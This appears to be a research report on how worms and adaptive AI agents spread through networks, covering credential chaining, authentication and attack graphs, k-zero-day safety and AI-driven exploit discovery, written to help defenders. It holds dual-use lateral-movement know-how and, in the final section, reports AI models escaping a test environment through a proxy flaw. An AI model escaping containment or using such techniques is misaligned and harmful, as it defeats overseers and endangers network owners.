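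The best-known victim of NotPetya is the shipping company Maersk, whose case the journalist Andy Greenberg described in 2018. Maersk had the infected accounting program on a computer in Odesa, and the worm spread from Ukraine through the company's worldwide network. Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. It had around 150 domain controllers, the servers that check logins, and relied on them to back one another up. NotPetya wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which was offline because of a power cut. Maersk used the data on that machine to rebuild its network.

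The controller in Ghana survived because a power outage had left NotPetya with no path to it. A more patient intruder could have waited for the power to come back. The controllers synchronized their data with one another, but this was no help once the worm could use administrators' credentials on all of them. A backup deliberately kept offline would have offered the same protection without relying on luck.

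NotPetya was still less capable than an adaptive agent. It could spread in two broad ways, both of which its creators had built in before release. It could not spread to a machine that was fully patched and accepted none of the stolen credentials, whereas an adaptive agent might then look for a configuration mistake. How far NotPetya could spread with stolen credentials depended on which accounts had logged in to which machines. Researchers have since measured these login patterns inside companies.

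### How quickly and how widely must defenders act?

Slammer spread too fast for anyone to contain, and Code Red stopped because it was programmed to, so neither outbreak shows what prompt action could have achieved. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated such action against a worm like Code Red on the 2001 internet. They tested blacklisting, which blocks all traffic from machines known to be infected, and content filtering, which blocks any traffic that matches a sample of the worm. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept the worm to 1% of vulnerable machines for 24 hours in 95% of simulated outbreaks.

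In the simulation of Code Red, blacklisting worked if everyone on the internet took part and blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. Each infected machine tried ten addresses a second, and about one address in 12,000 was vulnerable, so it took around 20 minutes to find another vulnerable machine. Blocking infected machines sooner kept the reproduction number, the average number of machines each one infects, below 1. The real Code Red would have given defenders somewhat longer, since its measured doubling time was 37 minutes, compared with a calculated time of about 14 minutes for the simulated worm.

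Defenders using content filtering had two hours to react because one sample of the worm was enough to block every copy. If a worm tried addresses ten times as fast, they could keep it to 10% of vulnerable machines only by reacting within about 18 minutes with filtering, or three minutes with blacklisting.

Filtering would help defenders much less against an adaptive agent. Moore and colleagues note that if a worm changes its traffic enough to need a new signature for each machine, filtering works no better than blacklisting. Defenders would then have to deal with each infected machine before it found another victim. If the agent needed ten hours per victim, they would have far longer to respond than they had with Code Red, but they would have to notice the agent without the flood of failed connections that a random scanner produces.

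The researchers then dropped the assumption that everyone takes part. With a two-hour reaction time, the results depended heavily on which networks filtered the traffic:

| Where filtering takes place | Paths between vulnerable machines covered | Vulnerable machines infected after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of 75% of networks | 74.6% | Over 25% |
| 20 best-connected internet providers | 95.0% | A minority |
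| 40 best-connected internet providers | 98.2% | Under 5% |

The big providers carried traffic between other networks, so filtering by twenty of them protected the internet better than filtering by the customers of several thousand networks. But filtering by the big providers worked only while the worm was fairly slow. When it tried 100 addresses a second, it infected at least 18% of vulnerable machines even if the 100 best-connected providers filtered it, however quickly they reacted.

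Those 100 providers covered 98.9% of the paths, so the worm was using the remaining 1.1%. Most of these open paths probably connected machines inside the same network. Such traffic never crosses a network's border, so about 0.7% of all paths stayed open even when every network filtered at its borders. A worm that got into a large network could therefore spread inside it unhindered. If the open paths had been spread evenly, the worm would have spread about ninety times more slowly, doubling roughly every two hours instead of every minute and a half.

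These figures describe the internet of 2001 and a worm that chose addresses at random, but the lesson about incomplete coverage probably applies more widely. A boundary that covers 99% of paths can stop a slow intruder but fail against one that makes enough attempts.

### Defences that depend on the network's shape

Protecting well-connected machines or people works only if the worm depends on them. In the university's address-book network, protecting users at random barely reduced the largest possible outbreak, but protecting the 10% with the largest address books almost eliminated it. Balthrop and colleagues calculated that the same strategy would have to cover about 87% of people in a network of recent email exchanges. That network came from a company department, so the difference may partly reflect the organisation and not just the kind of link.

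Protecting hubs is useless against a worm that scans at random inside a company, because almost every machine can contact every other and there are no hubs. It also fails on the network of shared administrator accounts that Balthrop and colleagues studied, where the machines have too many links. A defender who protected the machines with the largest address books would therefore do well against one sort of email virus but gain little against a worm like Nimda.

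One recommended defense is throttling, which limits how many new machines a computer can contact in a given time. The Nimda worm tried to infect about 400 web servers a second, while an ordinary computer contacts at most about one new web server a second. Limiting every computer to the normal rate would slow the worm by a factor of 400, so a spread that took a day would take more than a year. Throttling would work whichever network the worm used, but the worm would spread more easily if some computers lacked the limit.

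Throttling works only when malicious traffic looks different from normal traffic. An agent that reads a list of likely targets and contacts one every few minutes would stay well under the limit. It would spread more slowly than Nimda, but three or four successful logins might be enough to reach something valuable. Throttling is therefore better at protecting the internet from fast worms than at keeping a careful intruder from spreading within one company.

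### Are powerful exploits the real bottleneck?

Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, see exploits as the main obstacle to building a destructive worm. They focus on "elite exploits", which work against more than ten million systems and let an attacker run programs on another machine with high privileges and without any action by its user. They think making such an exploit is much harder than the rest of the work of building a worm, often by a factor of ten or more.

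Their main historical evidence is that two major worms used exploits from the 2017 leak within two months of it. They also point out that individual hackers regularly released large worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker, whereas states have been behind the recent major attacks. Code Red and Slammer fit this argument well, because little in the network stopped them once their creators had a suitable exploit.

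Between July 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records to estimate what AI could change. Respondents compared a world with no further AI progress to one in which a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, working alone, could use AI to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download and run the AI models, which had no safeguards.

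In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The median expert expected AI to reach the required level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos model dramatically improved exploit development in 2026.

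The survey was a pilot with only 17 to 21 respondents in each round, and they disagreed widely on some inputs, such as how willing states would be to release a worm. They had also read an earlier version of the report, which may have drawn their answers towards the views in it. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating the numbers as rough orders of magnitude. The survey is better evidence that informed people expect easier exploit development to raise the risk than it is of how much the risk would rise.

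Much of this is compatible with topology limiting a worm's spread. The survey is about how likely someone is to release a very damaging worm, while topology affects how far the worm spreads after release. A worm whose exploit works on ten million machines still needs a path to each of them. NotPetya, one of the report's two main examples, used credentials to take over machines that its exploits could not.

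The two views conflict more directly over adaptive agents. Halstead and Righetti consider only worms that cannot rewrite themselves after release, and they also exclude skill at lateral movement. The worm that Guan and colleagues built needed no zero-days, so an elite exploit may be sufficient for a major worm but not necessary.

That worm, however, ran on a flat network. In a well-segmented network, an agent may take over one segment through ordinary weaknesses but then need a powerful exploit to get through the firewall. If so, exploit development would still be a bottleneck, mainly at the boundaries between segments.

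## How much does it matter who can log in where?

An intruder with a stolen credential can log in to a machine as an administrator would, collect any credentials there, use one to log in to another machine, and repeat. Security researchers call this credential chaining. It is the clearest case of spread without a fixed exploit because no step needs a software flaw.

NotPetya did this automatically, but an AI agent could be more thorough, for example by looking for passwords in places a worm's author never thought of.

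An authentication graph shows how far such a chain can go. It has an edge from one machine to another when a credential found on the first gives access to the second. Researchers have drawn these graphs for several real organisations, and the results differ greatly.

### One network, with and without administrators' sessions

*The epidemiology of lateral movement* (Powell, 2019) maps a Windows network of 3,791 machines. An edge runs from one machine to another if a credential on the first gives administrator rights on the second, since an intruder generally needs those rights to steal the credentials there. Powell assumes that theft always succeeds and that nobody notices, so T is 1 and an intruder takes over every machine it can reach.

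Powell began with local accounts, whose credentials stay on a machine permanently. Some of these accounts also had administrator rights on other machines. After he merged near-duplicates, such as several laptops belonging to one person, the graph had 3,389 nodes and 8,747 edges. A machine could reach only 2.9 others on average. Two machines accepted logins from 1,853 others each, and these logins made up over 40% of the edges. An intruder on either of those two could reach almost no other machines, since the average would otherwise be much higher.

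Powell then added the administrators who look after many machines. A machine doesn't normally store their credentials, but it often holds them while the administrators are logged in. Using seven days of logs, he found such credentials on 362 machines, about a tenth of the network. Adding them increased the number of edges to 547,334 and the average reach to 373 machines, out of about 3,600.

The average of 373 is misleading, because few machines are likely to have a reach close to it. If each of the 362 machines could reach the whole network and no other machine could reach anything, the average would be about 362. Powell also found that only 35 of roughly 2,000 workstations could get to one of the 362 through local accounts. So around 400 machines can probably reach most of the network, while the other 3,200 can reach hardly any of it.

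An intruder that lands on a random machine would then have about a one in nine chance of taking over most of the network. If it lands on ten random machines, for example by sending phishing emails to many employees, the chance that at least one of them lets it do this rises to about 69%.

### Why a few logins create so many edges

Suppose an account has administrator rights on 2,000 machines and its credential is stored on ten. An intruder on any of those ten can log in to all 2,000, so this one account creates about 20,000 edges. In general, the number of edges an account creates is the number of machines it controls times the number where an intruder could find its credential. On Powell's network, the 362 machines gained an average of about 1,500 edges each. Privilege clustering is this concentration of wide access in a few accounts and on the few machines where those accounts are logged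 in.

A credential that gives limited access can also lead to one that gives more. Powell calls a machine an escalator if it holds an administrator's credential that can be used to log in directly to a machine holding a more powerful administrator's credential. One escalator held a credential that worked on 22 machines, one of which held a credential that worked on 2,450. Of the 362 machines with administrators' sessions, 348 were escalators.

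The most powerful accounts belong to domain administrators, who control the whole Windows network. They had 35 open sessions, and 149 machines were one login away from at least one of them. These machines included 78 of the network's 1,877 workstations, so phishing the user of a random workstation would have a 4% chance of putting an intruder one login away from full control.

Powell warns that his numbers describe one network and are of no interest to a general audience. He offers them to demonstrate a method that other defenders can use. An earlier study of a much larger organisation supports the warning, because nearly every machine there was a good place for an attacker to start.

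*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) analysed 8.5 days of logins in an organisation with almost 200,000 machines, along with its administrator rights and group memberships. Of 1,000 machines picked at random from those somebody had logged in to, 981 would each have let an intruder reach more than 1,000 others. The exact figures are confidential, but 1,000 is only about 0.5% of the network, so the real reach could be far larger.

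This was partly because some machines gave administrator rights to groups with thousands of members. An intruder could get into those machines with any member's account and didn't have to find a rare administrator's credential.

### Removing rights and credentials

Powell tested two general countermeasures by redrawing the graph. One stops local accounts from logging in remotely. The other is Remote Credential Guard, a Windows feature that keeps administrators' credentials on their own computers when they log in to another machine.

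| Network | Edges | Average reach | Most logins needed to reach any machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local accounts only | 8,747 | 2.9 | 5 |
| Local accounts only, without remote logins | 6,590 | 1.9 | 2 |
| Local accounts and administrators' sessions | 547,334 | 373 | 7 |
| Local accounts and administrators' sessions, with Remote Credential Guard | 431,401 | 270 | 6 |

Stopping remote logins by local accounts broke the long chains, but its effect on individual machines varied greatly. Powell compares two machines that could each reach 80 others. The first could log in to 26 directly and reached the rest through chains of up to five logins. The change reduced its reach from 80 to 3. The second could log in to 73 directly, and its reach fell only to 67. The change removed rights given to individual accounts but kept rights given to groups, so most of the second machine's access probably came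 through a group.

Both machines were among 56 that Powell calls spreaders because they stood out on measures such as how many machines they led to, how far away those machines were, and how many paths ran through them. An administrator looking for accounts with too many rights would easily notice the machine with 73 direct logins. The machine that relied on chains would be harder to spot, because no single account in the chain has alarming rights. Powell found that removing three access rights would separate the machines it could reach into two groups.

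Remote Credential Guard reduced the number of escalators from 348 to 262, and the number of machines one login away from a domain administrator from 149 to 94. However, it mostly helped servers, so the risk from phishing a workstation stayed the same. Powell notes that an intruder may be able to act through an administrator's session while it is open, without stealing the credential. The average reach was still 270, about ninety times what local accounts alone allowed.

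Dunagan and colleagues calculated a much larger reduction by selecting changes individually. Their software, also called Heat-ray, searches for small sets of rights and logins whose removal would break up the graph, and an administrator accepts or rejects each proposal. The researchers accepted only changes that seemed unlikely to stop anybody from working, following guidelines based on discussions with the organisation's administrators. After ten rounds, which took less than three hours, the number of starting machines that led to more than 1,000 others had fallen from 981 to 41.

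More than half of that improvement came from 78 changes in the first round. Nine removed administrator rights from large groups. The other 69 dealt with automated scripts that used one powerful account to log in to many machines. An intruder on any of those machines could steal the account and take over the rest. The scripts could do the same work through temporary accounts, each valid on a single machine. Most changes in later rounds stopped powerful accounts from logging in where they didn't need to.

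Changing only rights or only logins helped much less. Dunagan and colleagues found that removing all administrator rights from the riskiest groups left 503 of the 1,000 starting machines dangerous. Limiting each of the riskiest accounts to logging in on one machine left 776. Doing both left 240, still far more than 41.

In *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014) studied a different change, limiting how many users' credentials a computer can hold. They used logins from two ten-hour working days at Los Alamos National Laboratory, each with about 10,000 computers and over 8,000 users. They linked each user to the computers they had logged in to and measured the largest connected group.

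Theory predicts a threshold for this limit. Suppose each of n computers holds the credentials of d users, chosen at random from m users. An intruder that arrives on a computer using one credential finds d − 1 new ones there, and each of those is on about dn/m other computers. It can therefore spread widely if

d(d − 1)n/m

is above 1. About 9,000 of the 10,000 computers had only one user and so couldn't connect users to each other. Hagberg and his co-authors therefore set n to 1,000 and m to 10,000. The expression is then 0.6 for three credentials per computer and 1.2 for four, so large groups should appear at about four.

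The real logins followed much the same pattern when the researchers also limited how many computers each user could be logged in to. The largest group had 26 computers when both limits were three and 1,476 when both were five.

Hagberg and colleagues acknowledge that limiting users in this way may not be practical. When they limited only the computers, the sharp threshold disappeared, because a few users who logged in to many computers kept the graph connected. Shrinking the largest group by 90% then required a limit of two credentials per computer, which they also considered impractical.

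The graph is only a rough guide to an intruder's reach. It treats every login as a way to steal the other credentials on a computer, although an ordinary user's account often lacks the rights to do that. On the other hand, it leaves out computers that people's accounts could have opened but that nobody used that day.

Reducing the number of machines that hold administrators' credentials may also do little on a densely connected network. *D2M* (Freitas, Wicker and colleagues, 2020) simulated intruders on three real login graphs and varied how common these credentials were. On a network of 100 machines, intruders reached the domain controller in about 80% of simulations when the credentials were common or moderately common, and never when they were rarest. On the Los Alamos graph, they reached it at least 96% of the time at every setting. That graph had about 15 edges per machine, compared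 with fewer than three on the small network.

Freitas and colleagues had no data on where the credentials were, so they placed them at random. At the strictest setting, a network of 100 machines has only about one domain administrator's credential, which makes the result of zero less impressive. On the third network, with 2,039 machines, intruders succeeded less than 1% of the time at every setting. On two of the three networks, therefore, the shape of the graph mattered more than the number of credentials.

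### Gatekeepers

An intruder that wants a particular account may have to go through particular machines. On Powell's network, other machines could reach 16 of the 35 domain administrators' sessions. About 230 machines had a path to them, which is a lot to watch closely, so Powell looked for gatekeepers, machines on an unusually large share of the shortest paths to these sessions.

Powell first added up the paths to all 16 sessions. This total ranked a machine with 36 incoming edges that led to seven sessions above a machine with 132 incoming edges that led to only one session. But an intruder needs only one domain administrator's credential, so the second machine is at least as important to watch. Powell then changed the measure to count, for each machine, only the paths to the session for which that machine mattered most, and found seven gatekeepers.

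The number of gatekeepers falls if defenders have some chance of noticing each login. If that chance is 10%, an intruder can complete two logins unnoticed 81% of the time, but five only 59% of the time, so machines many logins from the target matter less. At this detection rate, the number of gatekeepers for one email server fell from five to two.

An intruder may still avoid a gatekeeper by taking a longer path. Some networks also have several good paths. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), an AI system found two parallel routes to the most powerful account on a test network.

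### Administrator tiers

Escalators often exist because powerful administrators log in to poorly protected machines. To prevent this, Microsoft recommends sorting machines and accounts into tiers. Tier 0 contains domain controllers and the accounts that manage them, Tier 1 contains other servers, and Tier 2 contains laptops, phones and their users.

*Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026) gives two rules for keeping the tiers apart. An account may control machines only in its own tier or a less powerful one, and nobody may expose a tier's credentials on a machine in a less powerful tier. If everyone follows both rules, an intruder on a laptop has no path to a server or a domain controller.

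Schroder and Park (2025) explain in *Securing Sideways* that an administrator who works on all three tiers should have three accounts, each with its own password and its own secret for generating login codes. The network then rejects any account that tries to log in to the wrong tier. Setting this up includes checking every group and user for stray rights. Schroder and Park argue for tiers by walking through an imagined ransomware attack, which shows how the defence should work but doesn't measure how well it does.

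Tiers limit the power an intruder can gain more than the number of machines it can take over. An account that manages every laptop belongs in Tier 2. If a helpdesk worker uses it to fix an infected laptop, the intruder could steal the credential and take over all the other laptops without anyone breaking either rule. On Powell's network, workstations were about half of all machines. To contain an intruder trying to spread as widely as possible, defenders would also have to divide up Tier 2, for example by giving each helpdesk account rights over only some of the laptops.

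Tiers also tend to break down over time. Ngo describes how administrators under pressure grant too many rights, overlook old ones, or log in to the wrong machines. On Powell's network, almost all the highest-tier administrators had logged in to machines below their tier. They most often used machines that one group of less powerful administrators could also access, so an intruder with an account from that group could gain access to about 3,000 more machines.

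Ngo cites a 2025 finding by Jared Atkinson that about 70% of users in the networks surveyed had at least one path to Tier 0. Atkinson works for SpecterOps, which sells software for finding such paths, so the networks may not be typical. Even so, the figure suggests that the problem Dunagan and colleagues measured in 2007 persists.

### What an intruder gains by waiting

Powell's graph covers seven days of logins, but he cites a 2017 study in which intruders went unnoticed for an average of 191 days. An intruder who stayed that long would have time to collect many more credentials as people log in.

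Suppose a company has 1,000 laptops, and each working day helpdesk staff log in to 20 of them at random with an account that controls all 1,000. A map of one day's logins would show the account's credential on 2% of the laptops. An intruder on one laptop has a 2% chance of getting the credential that day, but a 45% chance within 30 working days. An intruder on ten laptops has an 18% chance on the first day and a 99.8% chance within 30 working days.

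Credentials can also outlast the login that left them behind. As Hagberg and colleagues explain, one common kind often stays on a Windows machine after the user logs out, until the machine restarts or shuts down. That credential works until the user changes their password. Another kind expires after ten hours by default, though a computer can renew it for up to a week.

A defender could account for an intruder who waits by combining a month of logins into one graph, but this may exaggerate the intruder's reach. Suppose machine B holds a credential for C only on Monday, and A holds one for B only on Tuesday. The combined graph has a path from A to C, but an intruder that starts on A gets to B a day too late. Ngo avoids this by putting a time on each edge and counting only paths that never go back in time. But if the same person logs in to B every Monday, the intruder can wait on B until the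 next Monday and then reach C.

Dunagan and colleagues assumed for their main results that logins repeat, but they also tested the assumption most favourable to the defender, that no login happens again and each credential disappears immediately after use. Starting from 100 random machines in the organisation they studied, the median intruder could still reach over 700 others within a day and over 1,000 within four days.

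New connections also keep appearing. At the file-storage company Dropbox, Ho and colleagues removed routine activity and still found over 24,000 logins in 15 months that used a connection with no recent history, about 50 a day on a network of 2,327 machines. If each one set off an alarm, security staff would have far too many to investigate, and an intruder using a stolen credential for the first time could easily go unnoticed.

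Their detection system, Hopper, looks more specifically for chains of logins in which somebody switches to another person's credentials and then gets into a machine they couldn't have accessed with their own. Hopper caught 309 of 327 attacks, nearly all of them simulated, with fewer than nine false alarms a day. Ho and colleagues designed it to catch human attackers moving between machines manually. It might also catch an AI agent that switches credentials, since the agent would leave the same pattern in the logs, but security staff would have to respond before the agent moved on.

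### Accounts that software uses

Much of this evidence is about people's logins, but software logs in too. Hagberg and colleagues removed computers' own accounts from their data. At Dropbox, about 30 automated connections produced over 16 million logins. Ho and colleagues left these out because the accounts had few privileges, and the company's security team approved the list of exclusions. That seems reasonable for Dropbox, but the scripts that Dunagan and colleagues found used some of the most dangerous accounts in their organisation.

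Cloud services can link systems that have no connection on a company's own network. SpecterOps' *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025) describes a security test involving a tool on the code-storage service GitHub that finds passwords and keys in a company's files. The tool's alerts contained credentials for many unrelated systems, and an employee called it a "credential watering hole". The testers needed only one type of credential from it to reach their objective. An intruder that can read such alerts gains routes into several networks at once, and a map of any one of those networks would miss most of these routes.

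Some rights let an intruder take over an account without stealing its credential. Ngo's examples include the right to reset another user's password and the right to add members to a powerful group. SpecterOps (2025) argues that companies concentrate on stopping the wrong person from logging in and neglect these other routes. Powell's graph includes only administrator rights and open sessions, so his figures may understate how far an intruder with one of these other rights could get. The graph also leaves out software flaws.

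## Can an attack graph bound an intruder whose exploits are unknown?

An authentication graph shows which machines an intruder can reach with stolen credentials. An attack graph adds software flaws and firewall rules, so it can also show routes that combine flaws with credentials, such as breaking into a flawed web server and then logging in elsewhere with a password stored there. Software can draw these graphs automatically, but only from flaws that somebody has already reported, and an adaptive agent may find new ones. One way around this is to count how many unknown flaws an intruder would need to reach a target. The same count gives less protection against an intruder that can find such flaws easily.

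### How software builds an attack graph

MulVAL (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) is a program that collects facts about a network and applies general rules to them. The facts include which machines have known flaws, which services they run, which connections the firewalls allow and who has an account where. One rule is that an intruder takes over any service that it can connect to and that has a flaw exploitable over the network. Another is that an intruder on a machine can connect to anything that machine can. MulVAL applies its 24 rules repeatedly until they produce no new facts.

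In one example, a firewall lets the internet reach only a web server, which can connect to a file server. Each server has a known flaw, so an intruder can take over the web server and, from there, the file server. The office workstations load their programs from the file server, so the intruder can tamper with a program and wait for someone to run it. The intruder then controls a workstation that had no flaw of its own, which a machine-by-machine list of flaws would not have predicted.

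Ou and colleagues also tested MulVAL on a real network with about 700 users. A scan found four flaws on the workstations, but only one could be exploited over the network. The other three would give full control to someone who had already logged in, and the administrators trusted everyone who had an account. They patched the network flaw and could leave the other three, which avoided a reboot. That was reasonable if only trusted people could log in, but an intruder with a stolen password could have used any of the three unpatched flaws.

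MulVAL assumes that an intruder never loses access it has gained, and that gaining access never makes a later step harder. The program therefore doesn't have to consider the order of the steps, and it analysed 2,000 machines in 16 seconds on a 2005 computer. Without these assumptions, it might have to check every combination of compromised and uncompromised machines, and the number of combinations doubles with each machine added.

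Real intruders can lose access, for example when defenders clean a machine or a failed exploit crashes the service it targeted. Ignoring this can only exaggerate an intruder's reach, so it is safe to do when calculating an upper limit.

### Networks with no known flaws

Leaving out unknown flaws is a worse problem because it understates the intruder's reach. *k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two machines that accept remote logins through SSH. A firewall blocks outsiders from the second machine but not the first. Neither has a known flaw, so an attack graph shows no way in.

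The administrator could also restrict who may use SSH on the first machine, so that an intruder would need two different flaws to get to the second. Without the restriction, an intruder with one unknown flaw in SSH can take over the first machine and use the same flaw to get from there to the second. The attack graph doesn't show this benefit, since it already shows the network as secure.

MulVAL can look for such weaknesses by adding a hypothetical flaw to one kind of software, recalculating the attack graph, and repeating this for every other kind. On a simulated network of 1,000 machines with 20 kinds of software, this took 12 seconds. Trying all 190 pairs of hypothetical flaws took 273 seconds.

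### Counting the flaws an intruder would need

Wang and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called k-zero-day safety. They assume that every service reachable over the network has an unknown flaw, and that an intruder can use it from any machine it controls that can connect to the service. For a given target, k is the smallest number of different unknown flaws that would be enough to reach it:

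k = min over all attack sequences that reach the target of (number of distinct unknown flaws used).

A flaw used on several machines counts once toward k. Known but unpatched flaws and stolen credentials add nothing, because the intruder can use them without discovering anything new.

Suppose an outside intruder can connect to only the first of three machines. The first machine can connect only to the second, and the second only to the third. The machines run a web server, a file-sharing service and a database. If no known flaw or stored credential helps, the intruder needs one unknown flaw for each machine, so k is 3. If two of the machines run the same software, one flaw gives access to both and k is 2. If the first machine instead stores a password that works on the other two, k is 1.

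Wang and colleagues prove that computing k is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large network. Standard shortest-path methods don't work in general, because one step may require several things that the intruder must obtain separately, and because a flaw counts only once toward k, however often the intruder uses it. However, a defender can check fairly quickly whether k is at least some small fixed number, such as three, by trying every set of fewer flaws than that.

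The measure also assumes a complete attack graph, as Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues point out in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. In the example, a defender who didn't know about the stored password would think k was 3 when it was 1.

### When different software helps

Using different software on different machines often raises k, but not always. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the intruder can reach a fourth machine through any of three web servers. It needs one flaw for a web server and one for the fourth machine, so k is 2 whether or not the web servers run the same software.

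Variety can even make the fourth machine less safe. Suppose an intruder has a 10% chance of finding a flaw in any given web server program. If all three servers run the same program, it has a 10% chance of getting past them. If they run three different programs, it has three independent chances, and the probability that it finds a flaw in at least one program is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

The average number of web servers compromised is 0.3 in both cases, but identical servers are compromised together. Running different software therefore makes an intruder less likely to take over a large part of the network with one newly discovered flaw, but gives it more ways to reach a particular target. A defender worried about spread would also want to know how many machines an intruder could reach with one unknown flaw, with two, and so on, and k for a single target doesn't show this.

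The effect of a backup on k also depends on where the backup is placed. Wang and colleagues consider an intruder that wants to take over both a file server and its backup. In one location, the backup leaves k unchanged because the same flaw opens both machines. In another, k rises from 2 to 3. In a third, k falls to 1 because the file-copying connection gives the intruder an easier route to the original server.

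### What k is worth against AI

Wang and colleagues counted flaws because they thought nobody could measure how likely an intruder was to find one. They argue that a larger k is safer because an intruder is unlikely to have several suitable flaws at the same time. How much safer it is depends on q, the probability that the intruder finds a usable flaw in a given service. If the discoveries are independent, a path that needs k flaws succeeds with probability q^k.

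| Three machines in a row | k | Success if q = 0.1 | Success if q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different services | 3 | 0.001 | 0.512 |
| Two machines run the same software | 2 | 0.01 | 0.64 |
| A password on the first opens the other two | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

When q is 0.1, raising k from 1 to 3 cuts the intruder's chance of success from 10% to 0.1%. When q is 0.8, the same change cuts it only from 80% to about 51%. Lowering it to 0.1% would require a path on which the intruder has to exploit 31 different services in a row.

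Extra paths make this worse without changing k. Suppose ten paths lead to a target, and each needs three flaws that no other path uses. The intruder has about a 1% chance of finding a complete path at q = 0.1 and a 99.9% chance at q = 0.8.

The discoveries may also not be independent, since an agent that is good at finding flaws in one program is probably good at finding them in others. As an extreme case, suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent can break into any service and a 90% chance that it can break into none. The average q is still 0.1, but a path that needs three flaws succeeds 10% of the time instead of 0.1%.

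An agent that finds flaws as it goes doesn't need to have them all at the start. It can break into the first machine, stay there, and look for a way into the second, so k is partly a measure of delay. If each flaw took a week to find, three would take three weeks, or less if the agent looked for them in parallel. The delay would help defenders who find intruders within days, but not those who take months.

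### How easily do AI models find new flaws?

In October 2026, OpenAI ran a team of AI agents against the Linux kernel, the core program that controls a Linux machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that the agents confirmed 948 flaws that let an ordinary user gain full control, and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million. Markovic (2026), in *OpenAI's upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits*, puts the average cost at $1,279 per working exploit. OpenAI had reported only 24 such exploits in June, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026).

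Fadilpašić (2026) notes in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* that people were already discussing a third of these flaws publicly. The remaining two-thirds would still be over 600. For this kind of flaw in this version of Linux, q was effectively 1 for anyone with OpenAI's model and budget.

In an early run, OpenAI gave each agent a particular flaw to exploit, and the agents reported 200 successes. People checked and found that 20 of the agents had gained full control through a different, unknown flaw. Fixing only the assigned flaws would not have stopped those 20.

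These flaws work only for someone who already has some access to the machine, so they don't usually create an edge between two machines. But on an unpatched Linux machine, a stolen login with few rights can now lead to full control, and so to every credential on the machine. Some login graphs were already built on this assumption.

AI models also find flaws that an intruder can exploit over a network. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model, working by itself, wrote an exploit that gave someone without a login full control of a file server running the FreeBSD operating system. It also reports that the model combined four flaws to get out of a web browser and then past the operating system's own barrier. Wang and colleagues had considered it unlikely that an intruder would have several flaws that worked together.

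The Linux kernel handles network traffic, so a flaw there can sometimes let an intruder in from outside. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* reports that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, used the company's programming agent to find several such flaws. If the three machines in a row all run Linux, one such flaw might open them all, and k would be 1 even though they run three different services. MulVAL allows for this by treating the kernel as a network service, but a defender who listed only the web server, file-sharing service and database would miss it.

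Finding flaws no longer requires much skill or money. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how he used two free AI models, with no coding experience, to find a critical flaw in six hours in an add-on that more than 40,000 websites use. At the expensive end, The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI's new security model helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox.

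Estimating q for a particular target is still hard. Companies publish the flaws their models found, but seldom how often the models searched a program and found none. Linux, FreeBSD and Firefox are also open source, which makes them easier to study than a closed-source firewall. An intruder that can choose among thousands of programs will almost certainly find a flaw in one of them, but an intruder that needs a flaw in a specific login service might not find one.

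Defenders can use the same models to remove flaws. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of flaws fixed in each Linux kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000. If developers fix flaws faster than they add new ones, q should eventually fall. But the jump from 24 exploits to 948 in a few months suggests that a better model can find many flaws its predecessors missed, so a later model may find flaws in software where today's model finds none.

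So far, attackers seem to have relied more on exploiting known flaws quickly than on finding new ones. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers exploited 141 distinct flaws between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the rise to attackers quickly making exploits for serious flaws, often after the patch is out, rather than to a large number of zero-days. However, *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced that Google had identified the first zero-day exploit it believes an attacker developed with AI.

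A newly disclosed flaw lowers k until the defender installs the patch, because the intruder no longer has to discover it. For example, an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and one group of attackers was using it within four days of its disclosure. Five more groups followed within a week. An intruder who previously needed three unknown flaws may need only two after such a disclosure, even though the network's layout hasn't changed.

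### Is a missing edge really missing?

OpenAI's models escaped their test environment in July 2026 through a flaw in a proxy, a program that relays traffic. Wang and colleagues allow for flaws in such barriers by treating a firewall as another machine with its own unknown flaw. If a firewall blocks a connection, they keep the edge in the graph but require the intruder to exploit one extra flaw to use it.

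In one of their examples, an ordinary attack graph shows that outsiders can't reach a particular machine because two firewalls block them. Their measure gives a k of 4 because an intruder would need four different flaws, one in a web server, one in SSH that it could use twice, and one in each firewall. If both firewalls were the same model, one flaw might open both, and k would be 3.

This is a serious problem for segmentation. A company might divide its network into 50 segments and put the same model of firewall around each one. An intruder would then need to find only one flaw to open all 50. This might still be a good defence at q = 0.1, but at q = 0.8 an intruder would probably get through, and a map showing a small reachable set would be badly wrong.

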